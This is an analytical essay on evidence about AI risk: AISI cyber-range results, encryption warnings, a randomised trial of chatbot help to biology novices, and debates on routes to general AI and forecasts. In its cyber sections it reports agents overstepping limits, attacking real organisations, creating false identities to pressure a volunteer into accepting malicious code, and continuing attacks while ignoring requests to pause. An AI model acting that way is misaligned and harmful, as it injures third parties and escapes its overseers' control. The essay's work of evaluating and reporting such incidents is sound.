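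AISI also has a set of smaller tasks, each testing a single skill such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. It uses them to calculate a time horizon much as METR does, but with an 80% success rate and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts this horizon at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

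These estimates have the same weaknesses as METR's. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap on tokens.

AISI therefore built harder ranges, including one called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a way in, so a model must find one they didn't know about. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both Astra models had succeeded in every completed run. The agents got a goal and no further guidance. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built some of their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

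GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two and a half months later, needed 15.4 hours and $168. At that price a small criminal group could afford to attack dozens of networks, if it could get an unrestricted version of the model and the networks were no better defended than this one.

OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement about its own model. In August it wrote that Astra-class models might have critical abilities in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the highest level in its policy on dangerous abilities. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level for cybersecurity. OpenAI made the designation itself, so the Zero Energy result is useful as outside support.

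### When AISI's own test went wrong

AISI had an incident of its own in July. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%).

The rate differed greatly between models. Two of the actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs with such actions must have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of Sol's 35 (3%). The other five models took no such action in 44 combined runs, though a true rate as high as 7% would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

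In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the volunteer whose approval the code needed, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

These percentages are poor predictors of what would happen elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent. Later agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions, or how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

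AISI's incident was one of several. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring of each run. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, reports that it was ready to resume most of the work.

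### What governments have confirmed about encryption

Models' success in mathematics has also raised the worry that they could help break encryption. Much encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer. For numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, though a mathematical discovery could provide one.

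On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US agency responsible for codes and electronic intelligence, issued a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices. They confirmed that American AI companies have disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use, but said these discoveries do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption.

In a separate release the same day, NSA (2026) called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". It told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

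The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a threat that is years away can justify work today. Spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once somebody finds a method, so a message that must stay secret for twenty years needs protection against the methods of the 2040s. Some devices also have built-in encryption that is hard to replace after purchase.

Neither statement identifies the discoveries. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that an unnamed US official said the warning did not concern the theoretical findings Anthropic had published that week. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts see no evidence that AI has broken modern encryption. For now, the statements are good evidence that AI can find weaknesses that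 matter to governments, but no evidence that anyone can use it to read other people's messages.

### How much the test conditions explain

Much of this behaviour began with mistakes by the testers. In some of AISI's 122 runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also acted against real people in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Businesses often make such mistakes too, so if an agent stays within its limits only when it is set up correctly, a company should expect it to cross them eventually.

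AISI disclosed a set-up error in Zero Energy that let the models skip part of the outer defences. We don't know how many runs would have succeeded without the error, so the results are weaker evidence of the models' ability.

A stronger objection is that safeguards were missing in the July incident. OpenAI later built a test to measure how readily a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure. According to OpenAI, running the model with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product could make such attacks over 100 times rarer. Even if the reduction were much smaller, the incident would be weak evidence of what an ordinary ChatGPT user would see.

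Those safeguards protect people only when they are on. At OpenAI and AISI, trained staff had turned them off for legitimate reasons. Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can remove them. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. The gap may not hold, since the estimate is based on only two models.

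AISI's simulated networks also had no human defenders. Zero Energy ran automatic protection software, but nobody was there to notice an intruder and cut off the connection during a typical 15-hour run. Zero Energy also left out the cloud services that most organisations now depend on. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre accepts that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The result also does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

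In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models' abilities, since they might do better with larger budgets or more elaborate harnesses. It does not give a minimum success rate against real companies, because a good defence team could push the rate well below what AISI measured. However, Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and attackers can pick the weakest.

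Hugging Face was a real company with live systems, so a lack of defenders can't explain that attack. But the attack was unusual in that hundreds of agents worked on it together, using computing power that OpenAI was paying for. Few criminals could match that today. Defenders of real targets have also had some success. Hugging Face had cancelled the stolen credentials before OpenAI asked, and one cautious volunteer stopped the worst attempt in AISI's incident.

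None of these tests measured how much a model helps a human attacker. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of this question, in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges. The trial was designed to study less skilled attackers and ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview or either Astra model came out. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but it doesn't say how much of the work AI did.

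### Whether the companies are exaggerating

Marketing is a weak explanation in this case, although AI companies do have a motive to make their products sound powerful, and "too dangerous to release" can work as advertising. OpenAI had to admit that it had overlooked warnings for weeks and that its agents had attacked another company, which is poor publicity when it wants businesses to trust those agents. Hugging Face reported the intrusion before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved, and investigators whom OpenAI did not pay read the agents' transcripts.

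OpenAI still chose what to have investigated. METR and Redwood could not examine whether the company's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned remedies would work. A company that wanted to appear both powerful and responsible might prefer that investigators look at how ingenious its agents were rather than how it had supervised them. We should therefore trust the account of what the agents did more than OpenAI's assurances that it has fixed the problem.

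AISI doesn't sell models, but it exists to study dangerous AI, so it has some interest in finding it. Its results on the ranges are more persuasive than its warnings because they include failures. AISI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, which a tester who only wanted to alarm people would have had no reason to publish.

### Harm without general AI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had too little judgement to be good candidates for general AI, but they still got into a real company's servers. They misjudged how their own test worked and went on attacking for days after they had the answers they needed. They also got in each other's way, and one group complained that another was blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause. The attack succeeded because it depended on skill with computers, persistence and numbers, which the agents had.

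After the July attack, critics can no longer hold that models must become general before they can do serious harm. They can still argue that the gravest harms would require general AI, because the damage was limited and OpenAI could stop its agents once it noticed them. The incident fell short of the loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe.

The damage was also limited partly because the agents used their control of a company's servers mainly to look for clues about a test. A criminal or a hostile government would have had much worse uses for the same access.

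## A laboratory trial of whether chatbots help novices in biology

An AI agent can break into a server without human help, but making a biological weapon still takes people in a laboratory. The danger from a language model in biology therefore depends largely on uplift, which is how much more people achieve with a model than without it.

In the summer of 2025, a research non-profit called Active Site measured how much language models help beginners with laboratory work in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that people with language models were no more likely to finish the main tasks than people with only the internet. Critics of concerns about these models can fairly cite this result, but so few people finished that it does not rule out a moderate benefit.

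### How the trial worked

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received training only in safety and, before the random assignment, in the basics of using a chatbot. The staff who scored their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

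The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks of the trial. The researchers used versions without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, so those classifiers can't explain the result.

Participants attempted five tasks that model the work of producing a virus, and the virus they used was harmless. The primary endpoint, the main result the researchers had chosen in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded at all three.

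### How nine people decided the main result

If one more person had finished with a language model and one fewer without, the completion rates would have been 6.5% and 5.3%, and the headline result would have favoured the models. Luck could easily account for a change that small. But given five successes in the internet group, 13 people in the model group would have had to finish, rather than four, for the benefit to be statistically significant under the trial's own test.

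Hong and colleagues put the ratio of the two success rates at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, that interval corresponds to a success rate between 1.6% and about 17% for the group using models. The data are therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

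The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, a difference that a trial of this size would probably have detected. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, roughly a rise from 6.6% to 12.3%. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 350 people in each group.

Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. The second figure was far too high. But the predicted ratio of 2.25 is within the trial's interval, so the trial doesn't rule out that models roughly double success.

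### Signs of a smaller benefit

On single tasks, more people succeeded, so the comparison is more informative. These rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
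| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The difference in growing cells just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, with 80% of the model group succeeding against 62.5% of the other group. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. However, the researchers tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes and did not correct for the number of tests. If the models had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the four would look significant about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95^4).

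Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which used the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others and allowed for differences in skill between people. They estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices complete a task without a language model, about 28% would complete it with one, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that language models help at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

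People with language models also did better on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within tasks. These comparisons partly repeat one another, because nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. The most likely explanation is that the models helped modestly, but the trial was too small to confirm this.

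### Why written tests gave a different impression

Models had looked far more helpful in written tests than they did in the trial. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, novices with language models scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices may have used older models, but they probably also failed to get the best answers from the models they had.

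AISI reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria. But a written protocol does not show that a novice could complete the experiment. Hong and colleagues count AISI's hands-on work among earlier laboratory studies that were very small or short.

Scores on written tests can also stay low despite a large relative improvement. Zhang and co-authors reported in February 2026 that language models made novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions. The newsletter article *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices who used models were still usually wrong.

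One reason for the gap is that experts write the test questions, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a bad answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work, though a picture might have helped a model diagnose the problem. People in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

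Professionals seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report in which Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Whether practical skill is the obstacle

Tacit knowledge is what biologists call know-how that people gain only by doing the work. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that it limits how much AI can help an amateur, because people learn biology much as apprentices learn a trade. Her simplest example is moving liquid accurately between containers, which some students try more than 50 times before they get it right.

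The trial only partly supports Olvera. About four-fifths of the novices learned to measure liquids accurately without a teacher, and more than half of the internet group kept cells alive through the required stages. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for the reason she gives. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because they believe the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, a non-profit that developed the virology test and works to reduce biological risks, so they have some interest in the danger being taken seriously.

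Bad advice may have mattered as much as poor laboratory technique. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Part of that task is choosing the right materials and method, which requires no laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that only 29 of the 60 had a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

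This raises the apparent success rate at the bench from 21% (12/56) to 41% (12/29). If all 60 had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That assumption is optimistic, because the people who chose badly may also have been worse at the bench. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so practical skill remained an obstacle.

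In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera applies the arithmetic of long agent tasks to biology. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, all seven will succeed less than 1% of the time, so she thinks help with a few of them hardly matters. But if a model raised the chance for every step from 50% to 60%, the improvements would multiply, making overall success 3.6 times as likely, though still only 2.8%.

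Novices who succeeded at one task were also more likely to succeed at another. About 12% of the internet group produced the virus and 18% assembled the DNA. If the two were unrelated, we would expect one or two of the group's 76 members to manage both. At least five did, presumably because the same careful and persistent people tended to succeed at everything. An average novice's odds therefore understate what the most able novices can do. But the trial supplied the equipment and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project, so it provides little evidence about whether even these people could make a weapon.

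### Evidence on newer models

As of early December 2026, no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that newer models handle badly written questions better. These improvements are a good reason to expect more uplift today, but measuring it would require a trial with people.

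Written tests have become less useful for tracking the change. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer useful for comparing models, and that recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real risks. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. This is closer to daily laboratory work than an exam is, but it tests agents, not the people they might help.

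Few trials have been run, and Luca Righetti, a co-author of the 2025 trial, thinks skilled staff are harder to find than funding. He writes in a post for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, so it could reasonably spend a small part of that money on regular trials.

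### Why developers act before there is proof

In July 2025, while the trial was still running, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent High for biological and chemical risk. High is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm and described the rating as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices.

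Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for significant help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. In 2026 it judged that its models had reached only the lower threshold. Both companies were judging their own products, and neither could cite a trial showing that its newest models made novices dangerous.

The best argument for acting anyway is that waiting for trial results takes too long. METR notes that four leading models came out while the trial was running. A developer that waited for each result would usually be learning about a model it had already replaced. Righetti adds that good filters take months to build, and he wants companies to have them ready before a trial shows an urgent need. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching measures that don't work,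 while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm.

The possible harm is also very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unfiltered model added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an outbreak that killed a million people. That would be 100 expected deaths a year, which could justify considerable inconvenience. The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows the real probability, and people can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster.

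The forecasters give a slightly better guide to the danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold uplift is well outside the interval for mid-2025 models, so on this view those models less than doubled the likelihood. Righetti says several people lowered their estimates of present risk somewhat after seeing the result.

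Precaution also has drawbacks. If one biology question in a million came from an attacker and a filter wrongly blocked 1% of honest questions, it would turn away about 10,000 honest questions for each one from an attacker, including some from people working on vaccines. The filter also wouldn't affect open-weight models.

Sceptics doubt that the restrictions address the real reason attacks are rare. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, reports that biosecurity practitioners consider biological weapons both hard to make and poor weapons, because an attacker can't aim or time them. She argues that AI makes bombs and cyberattacks easier too, so it gives few people a new reason to choose biology. This probably holds for most attackers, but it is less reassuring about the few who want to kill as many people as possible, since they might be drawn to a virus that spreads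 uncontrollably. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that such people rarely have the necessary expertise. The trial was trying to measure whether AI can supply it.

Failure to rule out a risk is also a weak reason for permanent restrictions, since even a trial of 153 people couldn't rule out that chatbots double novices' success rate. The evidence is more direct in cybersecurity, where agents have carried out attacks themselves and their measured ability has risen quickly. In biology, the case for precaution is strongest for building and testing filters early, and for using them on new models whose effects nobody has measured. A company can loosen a filter on its own service within days, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

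Righetti wants developers to think in advance about which results should trigger safeguards. They should also say which results would let them relax. If a trial of several hundred people using current models found that the models raised novices' success by at most a fifth, a company would struggle to defend a filter that blocked thousands of honest researchers to stop novices.

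## If general AI comes from something other than language models

Nearly all the safety work described so far, from biology filters to simulated cyberattacks, concerns language models. Many critics expect general AI to come from something else. If they are right, general AI could be further off than progress in language models suggests, and much of today's safety work might be useless by the time it arrives.

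### Three routes to general AI

Developers might make language models general by giving them better memory, better tools and a way to keep learning after training. Language models might instead fall short of generality but help build a different kind of system that achieves it. Or people might discover a new kind of algorithm largely without help from language models.

Suppose agents based on Claude test thousands of network designs and find one that learns as efficiently as a person without predicting tokens. Critics who said language models could never become general would have been right, but the models would still have brought general AI closer.

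AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic, so there is a real possibility that language models will help develop a different kind of AI that is general. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez describes the worry that each new model will do more of the work on the next one, leaving less time to check that a model is safe before it starts helping. That could happen even if none of the models were general. A model that is not nearly good enough for most jobs might still be good enough at research to help find its own replacement, though nobody has a convincing argument either way.

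### Why language models might fall short

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), thinks text leaves out too much about the world. In his view, a system that learns mainly from text never learns enough about physical cause and effect to predict what its actions will do, so it plans badly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun still thinks the first general AI may well use deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

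Chollet, who judges a system by how efficiently it learns, favours programs that use a neural network to guide a search for rules. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the claim that language models can't learn efficiently, but don't show how much training Astra needed beforehand.

Some researchers who hope to build AI on the principles of the brain place more emphasis on continual learning. A language model's weights stop changing when its training ends. A harness can keep notes for it, but notes suit facts better than skills. A new nurse can write down where the ward keeps its supplies. After a year she can also recognise a patient who is about to get worse, but she couldn't pass that skill on through written notes.

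Companies do retrain their models every few months, which is a slow kind of continual learning. It is harder to see where new knowledge would come from. Over thousands of years, people built up science and law without anyone supplying the right answers, but reinforcement learning needs something to score each attempt. The proof checker Lean can do this for mathematical proofs, but a model that kept training itself on legal strategy or philosophy, with nothing reliable to correct it, could drift into nonsense.

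This objection fits METR's finding that models do much worse on tasks that require judgement. But it describes an unsolved problem, and such problems in AI have recently been solved quickly.

### Whether general AI is impossible

Other critics think that no algorithm will ever produce general AI. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that a computer can only run a mathematical model. They say nobody can construct an adequate model of human intelligence, because people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour is not ergodic.

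A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble as an example of a non-ergodic process. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 0.9 times the original money (1.5 × 0.6), a fall of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 130 times the stake, while the typical player has about half a cent left from each dollar.

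In machine learning, training lowers a model's average error on past examples. That error reliably predicts future error only if future examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, so good results in training and testing don't guarantee good results later.

Landgrebe and Smith answer two objections. The first relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They reply that the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. The second objection is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. They call this a conjecture about physics and add that a simulation would need the equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting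 particles, which nobody could measure.

Landgrebe and Smith are probably right that nobody will simulate a brain particle by particle, but a developer of general AI doesn't have to. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of them. They are materialists, and they accept that the human brain responds well to new situations without preparation, so some physical process can do it. They would have to show that no learning program could. They show only that such a program would have no guarantee of coping with new situations, which is also true of a person who moves to a new country.

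Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines won't cope with sequences absent from their training material. Astra's success in hidden games and Claude's work on open problems in mathematics are strong evidence against this. Some of their evidence is also outdated. To show how contamination inflates scores, they cite leading models' scores of roughly 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release. By April 2026, six months before their paper, Claude Mythos Preview had scored more than three times as high, though that benchmark has flaws too. They acknowledge that faulty benchmarks can't prove general AI impossible.

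### How long a new algorithm might take

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, disputes critics' common inference that general AI must be far off if it needs a new kind of algorithm. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Language models date from 2017, nine years ago, so he puts the median wait for an equally important advance at nine years. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is 16 years.

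In a standard form of the rule, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *a*/(*a* + *t*), where *a* is the number of years since the last advance. With *a* = 9, the chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so there is a 25% chance that the advance comes sooner. With *a* = 16, there is a 25% chance that it comes within about five years. From these figures, which are his own, Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks language models are a dead end should allow a 25% chance that the missing advance will arrive within three to five years.

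He also expects companies to exploit a new algorithm quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer (the network design behind language models), but companies spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computing power, and if language models stopped improving, they would try the available alternatives.

The same formula gives a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 27 years for an advance like language models, and 48 years for one like deep learning. General AI might also need more than one advance. If it needed two, each with an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of both arriving by then would be about 6%. And a rule based on a single interval is very weak evidence about a field that now has far more money and researchers. Alexander has still shown that needing a new algorithm is a poor reason to put general AI decades away, but he hasn't shown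 that it is near.

### What forecasters expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, released a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. The question was about scaling, and developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so a respondent could have been right about scaling alone and still have underestimated language models.

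The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about general AI, which it defined as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it does arrive by then, their median date is 2050. These figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%.

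The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects something similar much sooner. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. All the forecasters in the group think this will probably happen in 2027.
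- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Their estimates of the chance that this happens before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. If companies or governments did slow it, a later date wouldn't show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

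One reason for the gap between 2050 and 2027 is that Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on METR's November report on Anthropic, which came out after the institute's survey. They read the report as showing that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, then extended several trends to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Different definitions don't explain the gap, because beating the top experts is harder than beating nine professionals in ten.

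| What they extended | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much more productive AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra research speed from each point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

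The dates agree closely, but several of the methods share data from METR or Anthropic, so an error in those data would shift their dates together. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the most alarmed forecasters also belong to a small group of people who know one another, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is herself alarmed, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

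Zvi Mowshowitz, who also worries about the dangers of AI, thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam objects that, under forecasts like these, AI would by 2027 manage tasks that take a person years, whereas OpenAI's agents often fail at tasks that take a few hours.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

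Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18. Todd had argued in March 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030, so he has a reason to favour this finding, but he includes his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

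Longer forecasts have made the same mistake. Cotra and another researcher, Tom Davidson, forecast AI progress from the growth of computing power. According to a review quoted in a discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they predicted spending and chip prices quite well but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at the lower rate and 243-fold at the higher one.

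Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote a 2021 essay that predicted the years up to 2026 unusually well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of his errors. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not come. Scott Alexander, who wrote this assessment, was working with Kokotajlo on his next forecast.

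That forecast came from Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI starts to improve itself rapidly in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The group has since moved its estimates later, then earlier. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November he and his colleagues forecast that AI would replace all AI researchers, a harder goal, in 2027.

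Such swings suggest that new evidence could easily move the forecast again. The newsletter Second Thoughts had pointed out earlier that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI was providing only 17% of the uplift *AI 2027* had predicted by then. In November the forecasters calculated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given an acceleration that large less than a 4% chance. They concluded that the model was probably wrong, but such a surprising result could also mean that METR's estimate is too high.

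Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI, as they did in the biology trial, where far fewer novices with language models finished the main tasks than they had predicted. Still, their recent tendency to underestimate AI is a good reason to doubt confident predictions that general AI is decades away. It is much weaker evidence that general AI will arrive in any particular year, because most of the forecasts whose dates have passed were about narrower and nearer events.

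### Whether today's models tell us anything about general AI

If general AI does use a new algorithm, the usefulness of present-day safety work depends on how much of it would still help with later and more general systems. Some people who work on alignment think almost none of it would. In their view, the fear of general AI came from thinking about people, not chatbots. People can model the world, plan towards goals and deceive one another, and they fight bitterly over small differences in values. A machine that did all this better than people would be very dangerous.

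They accept that experiments have found little hidden plotting in language models, and conclude that these models aren't the kind of system they fear. In their view, the limits that keep the models from being general also keep them safe, so removing those limits to gain ability would remove the safety too. A company might make a seemingly small design change and still believe its systems were safe, although the evidence for that belief no longer applied.

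This argument dates from the chatbots of 2023, and part of it has proved wrong. It implied that language models would remain basically safe from accidents they caused themselves and would never produce outstanding science. Since then, models have helped to settle famous conjectures, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents have attacked a company that nobody told them to attack. Language models therefore have some of the dangerous abilities without a new algorithm, but the warning about small changes still holds.

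People who think language models provide useful evidence point out that a system trained to predict what people write must also predict what people decide, and could learn to pursue goals itself in the process. One relatively simple training method has also produced good results on a huge variety of tasks, which suggests that language models have captured at least some of what makes people intelligent.

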